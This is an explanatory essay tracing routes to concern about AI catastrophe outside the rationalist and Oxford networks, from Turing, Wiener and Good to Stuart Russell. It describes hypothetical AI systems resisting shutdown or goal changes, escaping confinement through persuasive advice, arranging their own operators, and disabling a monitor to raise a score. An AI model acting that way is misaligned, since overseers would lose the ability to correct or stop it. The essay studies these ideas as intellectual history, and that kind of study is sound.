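# Routes to concern about AI catastrophe outside the rationalist and Oxford networks

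## The two networks, their argument, and what counts as an independent route

An AI catastrophe is a disaster in which advanced artificial intelligence kills much or all of humanity, or permanently ends human control over the future. Two overlapping groups of writers and institutes developed much of the modern argument that this could happen. One formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The other formed around Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford.

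People outside the two networks have come to a similar concern. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about machines escaping human control between 1951 and 1965, long before either institute existed. Later examples are Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI; Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's neural networks. Agreement among such different people looks like good evidence that the concern is sound, but how good depends on whether they reached it separately or took it, directly or indirectly, from the same few writers.

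### The rationalist and Oxford networks

The rationalist network consists of Yudkowsky, MIRI, the discussion forum LessWrong, and the people and groups that grew up around them. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first purpose was to build advanced AI, in the belief that a safe system could do enormous good. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe a later shift towards the safety problems such a system would pose, though they could not date it. The institute took its present name in 2013, though Burden et al. give the year as 2012.

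The network's main text on catastrophe is Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he had drafted by August 2006. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that people expect a machine to have human motives because every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was human. He also wrote that he knew of no major works on the topic to cite.

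The Oxford network consists of Bostrom, FHI, and the organisations and funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. FHI opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. Its early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI kept growing. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly praised. The book became the standard statement of the argument for most readers outside the field.

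The two networks are closely linked. FHI started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it. Bostrom co-edited the volume in which Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom and Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, for comments. Bostrom later quoted the chapter in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The two men wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI co-authored another with Yudkowsky, about systems that accept correction.

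In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length online about whether generally intelligent AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom share much of the same reasoning, so treating them as two separate sources for the argument counts that reasoning twice.

The two networks had different funders for some time. MIRI supported Yudkowsky's work, according to a note on his page for the chapter (2007). FHI drew about 60% of its funds between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, which the computing entrepreneur James Martin had endowed. Another 20% came from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, only later became FHI's largest backer, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

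### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Bostrom arranged their material differently, but the argument that they made standard comes down to four premises:

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability.
2. Their objectives may differ from what people want.
3. Capable agents tend to seek control, whatever their goal.
4. The result could be irreversible.

Bostrom calls the kind of machine in the opening premise a "superintelligence", meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Yudkowsky argues that such a machine would matter by comparing species. Humans, with poor claws and teeth, came to dominate other animals because of a gap in intelligence like the one between humans and mice. That gap is far larger than the one between Einstein and an average person, which is what people think of when they hear "intelligence". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic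 Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI's summary of its case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, adds Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. This idea concerns how fast the change would come, and the premise would also hold if machines overtook people slowly.

The premise about objectives rests on what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly skilled in this sense and use that skill to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open how likely a bad goal is. An argument for real danger also requires the premise that people will find it hard to give a machine the goal they have in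 mind.

In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI system whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Capping the task at a million paperclips does not obviously help, because the system can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it always gains a little by using more matter and energy to count again. Yudkowsky divided failures of this kind into technical ones, where the program does not work as its builders think, and philosophical ones, where it does but they asked for the wrong thing. Researchers now use "alignment" for the whole problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

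A sceptic can accept this much. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of the argument, a list of premises and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AI systems are not "automatically nice".

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the premise about control in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro (2008) opens with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so any plan that ends with someone turning it off serves that goal poorly. It would also play less chess if someone rewrote its goal, so plans that protect the goal do better. Faster algorithms would improve every later game, and energy, matter and computing time help with chess as they help with nearly anything else. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death or dislikes people, and it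 doesn't depend on the goal being chess.

The example rests on a theorem from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk at Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore drive in circles, paying for petrol without ever being better off. Under the theorem, an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a value, multiplied each value by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. Omohundro inferred that a system able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and end up close to this ideal, with a clearly stated goal that it had reason to protect. He allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might gain by adopting a new goal of retaliating against attackers, if its enemies could see the change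 and would keep away.

Bostrom, crediting Omohundro, used the name instrumental convergence for the idea that capable agents with very different goals share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources or control. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and pointed out that people have a reason to file their tax returns but nobody calls that a drive. He also limited the claim, noting that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks an easy way to gather resources or has rivals as strong as itself.

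Critics have attacked this premise more than once. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, while members of his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted against it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, objected that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. A chess program, for example, searches only board positions, which don't include its power switch. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's reasoning applies to systems that can predict the effects of their actions in the world, including their own shutdown. The dispute is therefore about whether people will build such systems and what goals those systems will have.

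Two further doubts come from people who take the risk seriously. Burden et al. observe that humans do not obviously maximise anything, so a machine could presumably reach human-level intelligence without maximising anything either. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, argued in 2019 that many uses of very capable AI need no agent with goals of its own, and that companies would tend to build separate services. Yudkowsky himself had advised against predictions about all possible minds in the 2006 draft. He thought the useful task was to find one design whose good effects its builders could justify in advance.

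The remaining premise is that people may be unable to recover from an AI accident, which would make it a catastrophe. Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge falls, they build the next one differently. But after a loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that act against their interests, there may be no next attempt. Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers the extreme cases, in which intelligent life that began on Earth dies out or permanently loses part of its potential.

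In their paper on correction, Armstrong, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein examined what value an AI system should place on someone pressing its off switch. If the value is low, the system has reason to prevent the press, and if it is high, the system has reason to provoke it. According to Burden et al.'s account of the result, a system designed to be exactly indifferent has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. All three designs lack corrigibility, which means that the people in charge can easily correct the system.

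The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Someone may have strong evidence of their own for one premise, such as how fast AI is improving, and have taken the other three from a book.

### Why the origin of a judgement matters

An argument's soundness does not depend on who made it, so a reader who can check every premise can ignore its source. Most people cannot check them all, and they reasonably give some weight to well-informed people's acceptance of the conclusion. For them, it matters how many of those well-informed people formed their judgements independently.

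In an invented example, someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is real. They then hear that an expert is concerned, which they think is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the first number by its factor, which is three here.

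| What the person hears | Factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One judgement | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent judgements | 3 × 3 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Two judgements, where the second expert only repeats the first | 3 × 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two judgements, where the second is partly dependent | 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 to 9 | about 33% |

An expert who only repeats a colleague adds no evidence, because they would have said the same thing if the colleague were wrong. A hundred such experts add no evidence either. Partial dependence is probably the most common case in practice. One expert hears the argument from another, then does some checking that could change their mind.

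Independence in this calculation means that the experts are independent of one another, and distance from the two networks does not guarantee that. Two researchers who have never read Bostrom still share most of their evidence if they both became alarmed by the same chatbot in the same month.

Experts who looked into the matter and were not concerned also count as evidence. Suppose that 60% of experts would be concerned if the risk were real and 20% if it were not, so that each concerned expert triples the odds. Then 40% would be unconcerned if the risk were real and 80% if it were not, so each unconcerned expert halves the odds. Two independent concerned experts and one unconcerned expert leave the probability at about 33%. A list of only the concerned experts will therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

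### Four kinds of independence

A route is the sequence of evidence, arguments and contacts through which a person or research tradition became concerned, and it can be independent in several senses.

- Independence of origin: the concern began before, or without, contact with the two networks.
- Independence of reasons: the reasons a person gives rest on evidence or argument that does not come from the networks.
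- Institutional independence: the person's money, posts and collaborators do not come from the networks.
- Counterfactual independence: the concern would have arisen even if the founding figures, chiefly Yudkowsky and Bostrom, had never written.

A person can have any of these without the others. For example, a programmer in 1985 might see a stock-control program meet its target by cancelling customers' orders, and write a memo about what a more powerful program might do. If she reads *Superintelligence* thirty years later and from then on argues only from the paperclip example and the orthogonality thesis, her concern still has an independent origin, but the reasons she now gives come from the two networks.

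A student might instead learn about instrumental convergence on LessWrong. Some years later, he trains software agents for a different purpose and finds that several of them disable a monitoring program whenever that raises their score. He got the idea from the network but found this evidence himself, so not everyone who once read Yudkowsky is just repeating him. Because the experiment could have come out differently, its result adds evidence that rereading the book would not. It probably adds less than a full factor of three, since he knew what to look for and already had a name for it.

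Who funds a person's work is a separate question from where their argument came from. An economics professor who is paid entirely by a state university, but reads *Superintelligence* and repeats it in his lectures, has only institutional independence. His colleague has proved her own mathematical result about off switches, and Open Philanthropy pays for her students. Her funder has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, though it may have influenced which problem she chose.

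Counterfactual independence is the hardest of the four to establish, because it concerns a history that did not happen. Suppose a biologist who has had no contact with either network becomes alarmed by a safety test that an AI company has published. The company ran the test only because its safety staff had met through LessWrong, so without the founding figures there would have been no test for her to read. Now suppose a chemist learned the whole argument from Yudkowsky's chapter, a month before a friend was going to lend her a book by Norbert Wiener that would have worried her just as much. Her concern came from the network, but she would have developed it anyway.

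### Questions for each case, and the limits of memory

Four questions help to place a person among these distinctions: what started their concern and when, what contact they had with the networks before then, which of the four premises rest on their own evidence, and who paid for their work.

Dates help a good deal in judging whether a route is independent. A concern recorded before 2000 cannot have come from either institute. After 2014, with a bestseller on the subject and wide press coverage, some contact is likely even where nobody mentions it. The question about premises needs a separate answer for each one, because a researcher who has built powerful systems may know firsthand how fast they improve but have no special knowledge of how they would respond to an attempt to switch them off. Dates matter for funding too, since a grant through FHI in 2010 was mostly Martin School money and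 one in 2018 probably was not.

Omohundro is a useful test case. His main tool, the theorem about consistent preferences, comes from mid-century economics, so a large part of his reasoning does not depend on the networks. But in his Memphis talk he credited Carl Shulman's comments for several additions to the paper, and credited Shulman with the exception about retaliation. Shulman co-wrote MIRI's summary of its case with Yudkowsky and others, and it lists him as a visiting fellow of the institute. Omohundro was therefore in contact with the networks by March 2008. It seems fair to call his reasons largely independent, but the acknowledgement does not show who influenced whom on the central idea, so its origin remains open.

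Much of the evidence on other cases is autobiographical, and people usually give these accounts years later, often once they are famous for the opinion. They may forget a lecture or conversation that mattered at the time, and they tend to remember a slow change of mind as one striking moment. A scientist may also prefer not to mention a group with an eccentric reputation, or may thank it more warmly than it deserves. An interviewee's failure to mention a person or group is therefore weak evidence that they had no influence.

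Later accounts of FHI's beginnings, for example, have acknowledged limits. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats the institute's legend that Bostrom won his first funding because he happened to sit beside James Martin at a donors' dinner, but adds that after twenty years the details are hazy. Sandberg, who worked there from 2006, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Drafts, conference programmes, letters, grant records and notes of thanks from the time are safer sources where they exist. A footnote to Yudkowsky's 2006 draft thanks thirteen people by name, a list few authors could reproduce from memory two decades later.

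## Turing, Wiener and Good: warnings from 1951 to 1965

The computing pioneers broadcast or published their warnings at the time, so the evidence for them does not depend on anyone's memory. Alan Turing spoke on the radio in 1951, Norbert Wiener wrote in the journal *Science* in 1960, and I. J. Good's paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" appeared in 1965. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not yet born, so they cannot have influenced any of the three. It is harder to establish how much the three relied on one another, and how much of the four-premise argument they already had.

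### Turing: machines that outthink people

Turing, the British mathematician who had described a general-purpose computer on paper in the 1930s, gave two talks on BBC radio. In one, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), he argued that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. His mother recalled that he only found the courage to listen the second time.

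His case rested on his own earlier mathematics. A general-purpose computer can imitate any other calculating machine if it has the right instructions and enough memory and time. So if the brain works by steps that someone could write down as instructions, a computer could go through the same steps. This reasoning doesn't limit machines to human ability. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which Turing said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, and asked where that would leave them. The harm he describes there is to human pride. Perhaps people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, but he thought the species would still feel greatly humbled.

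Turing (1951) went further in his other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for The '51 Society, a discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

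The "therefore" skips a step, because long life and clever company would explain how machines could take control but would give them no reason to do so. Chess programs now beat every human player and show no tendency to seek control of anything. Butler had supplied this step with an analogy to evolution. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, writing on LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), begins his timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* with an 1863 essay by Butler. In it, Butler predicted that people would become the "inferior race" beside their machines and called for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

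### Wiener: the wrong purpose, carried out too fast

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave his warning in a lecture to a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959 and published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine could produce something nobody had put into it, and that people might not always be able to step in and change its course. Many people, he observed, denied the first point and concluded from this that they would always be able to intervene.

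His main evidence was a draughts program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for such things as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest score. The IBM program could also revise its weights. From time to time it stopped playing, went through the record of past games, and worked out which weights best distinguished wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. It still played clumsily near the end of a game because it used the same strategy at every stage.

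Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand everything such a machine did, but he objected that they might understand it too late, like a driver who reacts to a wall only after hitting it. He compared the problem with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients can't stand, even though their muscles and motor nerves may be sound, because no signals come back about the body's position. Someone beside a working off switch has much the same problem if he doesn't know when to use it, a difficulty Turing had left out.

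Speed would matter less if machines always did what people wanted. Wiener's examples are of machines that do exactly what someone told them to do:

- A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. Before the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that he can't sell.
- A learning machine controls missiles. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it trains on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points and lose the country.

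Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story of a man who wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that if people can't interfere with a fast machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell later made this sentence central to his own argument.

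Engineers now call the factory's fault "reward misspecification", a gap between the measure a system is trained to maximise and what its designers wanted. The argument applies to any machine that has a poorly chosen objective and acts faster than people can check it, even if it lacks superhuman general intelligence. Wiener expected the brain to remain superior at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least", though he saw no fixed limit to how far machines could advance.

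In another passage, Wiener compared machines with slaves. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he argued that the two do not go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have managed his Roman master. He wrote that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines became more capable. This argument is weaker than the bottle factory example, because a slave has wishes of his own from the start and Wiener gave no reason why a machine should.

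### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose draughts program had beaten him and become Wiener's best example, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces only what people have put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

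This is a good reply to the passage on slavery, and a useful warning against reading human motives into machines. It is a much weaker reply to the bottle factory example. The factory has no will, does not malfunction, and follows its owner's specification exactly. The owner loses his money because he specified something he did not want. Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from is therefore compatible with Wiener's main point.

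The two men also used "put in" in different senses. Samuel put in the rule by which his program revised its weights, and in that sense everything it did came from him. But he had not put in, or foreseen, the play that beat him, or he would have known how to answer it. Safety depends on foresight, because the designer must know what a machine will do early enough to prevent harm.

Samuel conceded more than he may have noticed when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions". Omohundro's chess-playing robot derives such an intention, in exactly Samuel's sense, when it infers from a programmer's harmless instruction that it should stay switched on. Samuel could have replied, correctly, that no machine of 1960 could draw such an inference, but his argument was about machines in general.

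Samuel did not change his mind. P. R. Masani, a mathematician at Pittsburgh, later asked him to comment on another of Wiener's papers, and Samuel replied that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. Anyone who cites Wiener as an early expert who shared the concern should also cite Samuel, an expert who rejected it and knew the program better.

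### Good: the last invention

Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) revised an April 1963 draft based on talks from the previous months. Its opening claim sounds like the opposite of a warning: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

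The feedback argument takes him only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on, in what Good named an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
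5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps follow from the definition. The fourth also assumes that each improvement does not make the next one much harder to find. In an invented example, if every generation designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first after fifty generations. But if good ideas become scarcer and each gain is half the last, starting from 10%, capability never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition is consistent with both cases.

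Good did answer two other objections. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had argued on television in August 1962 that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man when there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price, but he gave no basis for that figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

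Most of the risk lies in the condition in the last step, to which Good gave half a sentence. The condition is also nearly circular, because people could trust a machine's instructions for controlling it only if they already had good reason to trust the machine. Good did see that the outcome might be bad. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested, half seriously, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but he added that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant.

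Some of his technical guesses look good today. He expected the first such machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle ordinary language well. He was wrong about the date, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

The filmmaker James Barrat, whose book on AI risk includes a chapter on Good, presents the concern as a change of mind late in Good's life. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote a biographical note in 1998 for an award from a society of computer engineers. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Good's former assistant later gave Barrat a copy. Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence about survival and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced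 by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Barrat is the only source for the note, and he argues for the same conclusion in his book. Still, he quotes the note at some length, and it fits what Good had published earlier. As lukeprog shows, Good described the explosion as early as 1959 and wrote that it might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he had worked out why Turing's off switch might fail. A machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good had therefore been thinking about the danger for decades, and by 1998 he seems to have changed his mind about how likely it was. He wrote the note two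 years before MIRI was founded, and the reason he gives in it, rivalry between nations, is not one of the four premises.

### Which premises were already there

| Premise | Turing, 1951 | Wiener, 1960 | Good, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may exceed human ability | Yes, soon after they begin to think | Yes in speed and at some tasks, with no fixed limit | Yes, through repeated redesign |
| Their objectives may differ from what people want | Not argued | Yes, his main point | Only implied by the condition of docility |
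| Capable agents tend to seek control | Predicted, with no reason given | Suggested by the comparison with slaves | Not argued |
| The result could be irreversible | Implied by the loss of control | Yes, for fast machines and nuclear war | Implied by people becoming redundant |

None of the three made the whole argument in the text he is best remembered for. Wiener's article and Good's paper together contain most of it, including the premise about objectives in a form that nobody has improved on much. The premise about control was the weakest in all of their writing. Good's 1970 account comes closest, since his machine takes one sensible step after another to stay on, but he presented it as a story about one machine and did not argue that almost any goal would give a machine the same reason to stay on. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program protects itself, gathers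 resources and fakes its own death. Nobody made the general claim, instrumental convergence, until Omohundro.

There was also no organised research. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the dangers and safeguards by 1980. Nobody seems to have founded one, and the Singularity Institute came thirty years after his proposal. Burden et al. describe nearly all the work before 2000 as speculation, and say this changed when writers began to use decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to reason about how such machines would behave. Decision theory was available in the 1940s, so a lack of tools does not explain the delay.

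### From Good to Vinge and Yudkowsky

Good's idea reached the rationalist network mainly through Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought physical extinction was possible.

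Vinge also argued that confining such a machine would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did and communicated with them only through a narrow channel. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Wiener had worried that a fast machine would finish before its owners noticed anything, while Vinge worried that it would use its speed to escape them.

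The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point beyond which technical progress becomes too rapid to comprehend, and Vinge's essay later made the term popular. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose *Our Final Century* is about how civilisation might end, nevertheless placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

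Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. He turned to safety only around 2000. The institute he founded that year had Vinge's word "singularity" in its name, and a summary of its case by Yudkowsky and colleagues opens with Good's 1965 argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), also at MIRI, listed Turing's 1951 work and four of Good's papers among earlier discussions of the subject. That list shows only that they knew the works by 2012. The institute's name and Yudkowsky's early reading are better evidence of influence because they date from the start.

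The Extropians mailing list was another channel. It began in 1991 and brought together people enthusiastic about future technology. According to lukeprog, its members first discussed many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public.

There is much less sign that Wiener influenced LessWrong directly. In a post there, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor was struck by how strongly the article overlapped with the forum's discussions, which suggests that the contributor had not learnt the problem from Wiener. Forum members may have received his idea second-hand. They could also have reached it independently, since most people have heard a story about a wish that goes wrong.

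Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He had become alarmed after talking to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reading Kurzweil's book on intelligent machines and the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men welcomed the future that frightened Joy. Moravec had written in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he thought a culture had to press on with them to remain viable. Joy instead proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. His warning reached a large audience without help from the rationalist or Oxford networks. But it had some of the same intellectual origins as their concerns, since Kurzweil and Moravec were part of the same body of thought about machines overtaking people.

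### Common ancestors

The pioneers were entirely independent of both networks but only partly independent of one another. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, where the two men talked about intelligent machines. Anyone counting them as three expert judgements should therefore give the second and third less weight than the first. They also relied mostly on reasoning, because they had little to observe. Wiener had a program that played draughts, and Good had evaluated an early neural network for IBM.

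Yudkowsky took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, largely through Vinge, so his endorsement of it is not an independent discovery. The same holds for later scientists who took their ideas from the early texts. A scientist who learnt about the danger of badly chosen purposes from Wiener owes the networks nothing for that idea, and may have reached it by a different path from anyone on LessWrong. But if another scientist took the intelligence explosion from Good's paper and has not tested it further, that scientist's agreement with Yudkowsky on this point should count only as Good's judgement.

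## Stuart Russell: from the standard model of AI to the control problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has quoted Turing, Wiener and Good in his warnings about AI. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In the first edition, published in 1995, they asked what would happen if AI succeeded, five years before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. But Russell did not become convinced that the question was urgent until 2013, and by then he and Norvig had cited Yudkowsky in print. How independent he was of the rationalist and Oxford networks therefore depends on which parts of his argument he already had when he encountered their work.

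### A question from a novel

Russell had wanted to build intelligent machines since childhood. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, he recalls trying to make a pocket calculator intelligent with a program of 36 keystrokes. He then wrote a chess program for a supercomputer at Imperial College London, on a two-foot stack of punched cards.

Soon after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s, Russell read David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist causes consternation by asking a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell thought someone could ask the leaders of his own field a similar question: "What if you succeed?" They wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people, and had given little or no thought to what would happen if they did.

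He and Norvig called the final section of their 1995 edition "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell writes that it pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but contained no firm conclusion. His slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, from 2014 or later, reproduce two passages that appear to come from this section. One is a retelling of Lodge's scene, followed by the question of why anyone should worry, since intelligent computers are clearly more useful than unintelligent ones. The other mentions that the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work later alarmed Bill Joy, thought humanity's survival might matter less once humans had created a higher intelligence. It ends, "Something to think about, anyway." The tone is curious and a little amused.

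Russell's later argument also drew on his own research. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose the actions that bring more of it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) recounts how Russell reversed this approach in 1998 and later refined the new method, inverse reinforcement learning, with Andrew Ng. In this method, the program observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward that person seems to be pursuing. If a driver is late but still stops at every red light, for instance, the program can infer that she cares about more than arriving on time.

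The inference is often ambiguous. At the University of Texas, a two-armed robot watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate. This did not show whether forks always go to the left of plates or always go on that spot on the table, so the robot needed a few more demonstrations to learn the pattern. Russell says he did not connect the method with controlling advanced AI until 2014.

### From question to warning, 2010 to 2014

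Russell and Norvig gave the dangers of AI much more attention in their third edition (2010). MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* quotes from the section on risks. They covered five of them, such as unemployment and misuse, in a paragraph or two each, and then spent three and a half pages on the possible end of the human race. They described three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software:

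- It may misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system could detect an attack that is not happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
- It may have the wrong objective. The surest way to minimise human suffering is to kill everyone as soon as possible, because people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- It may learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended, which they considered the most serious danger.

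The suffering example contains the core of Russell's later argument. Russell and his co-author drew on other people for the danger from learning. They quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and cited Omohundro on the chess program. They also credited Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, with a similar example. Minsky had suggested that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

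So Russell had contact with the rationalist network's main text by 2010 at the latest, although we can't tell from the citation whether he or Norvig found it. He also writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He does not name them, but the textbook's citations are a reasonable guide to who they were.

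By 2013 Russell believed this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, though his account of those years gives no event or argument that persuaded him. In the same year he organised a panel on the effects of AI at a major international conference, and one of the four other speakers was Anders Sandberg of FHI. Time reports that an email from Human Rights Watch also led him to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. That campaign concerns people using machines to kill, which is a different problem from losing control of the machines.

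Russell first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, speaking to an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He told them that there would be pandemonium if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, but that people had barely reacted to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI. In April 2014 he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article in the *Huffington Post* that repeated a line from the talk. He writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his field posed a potential risk to humanity.

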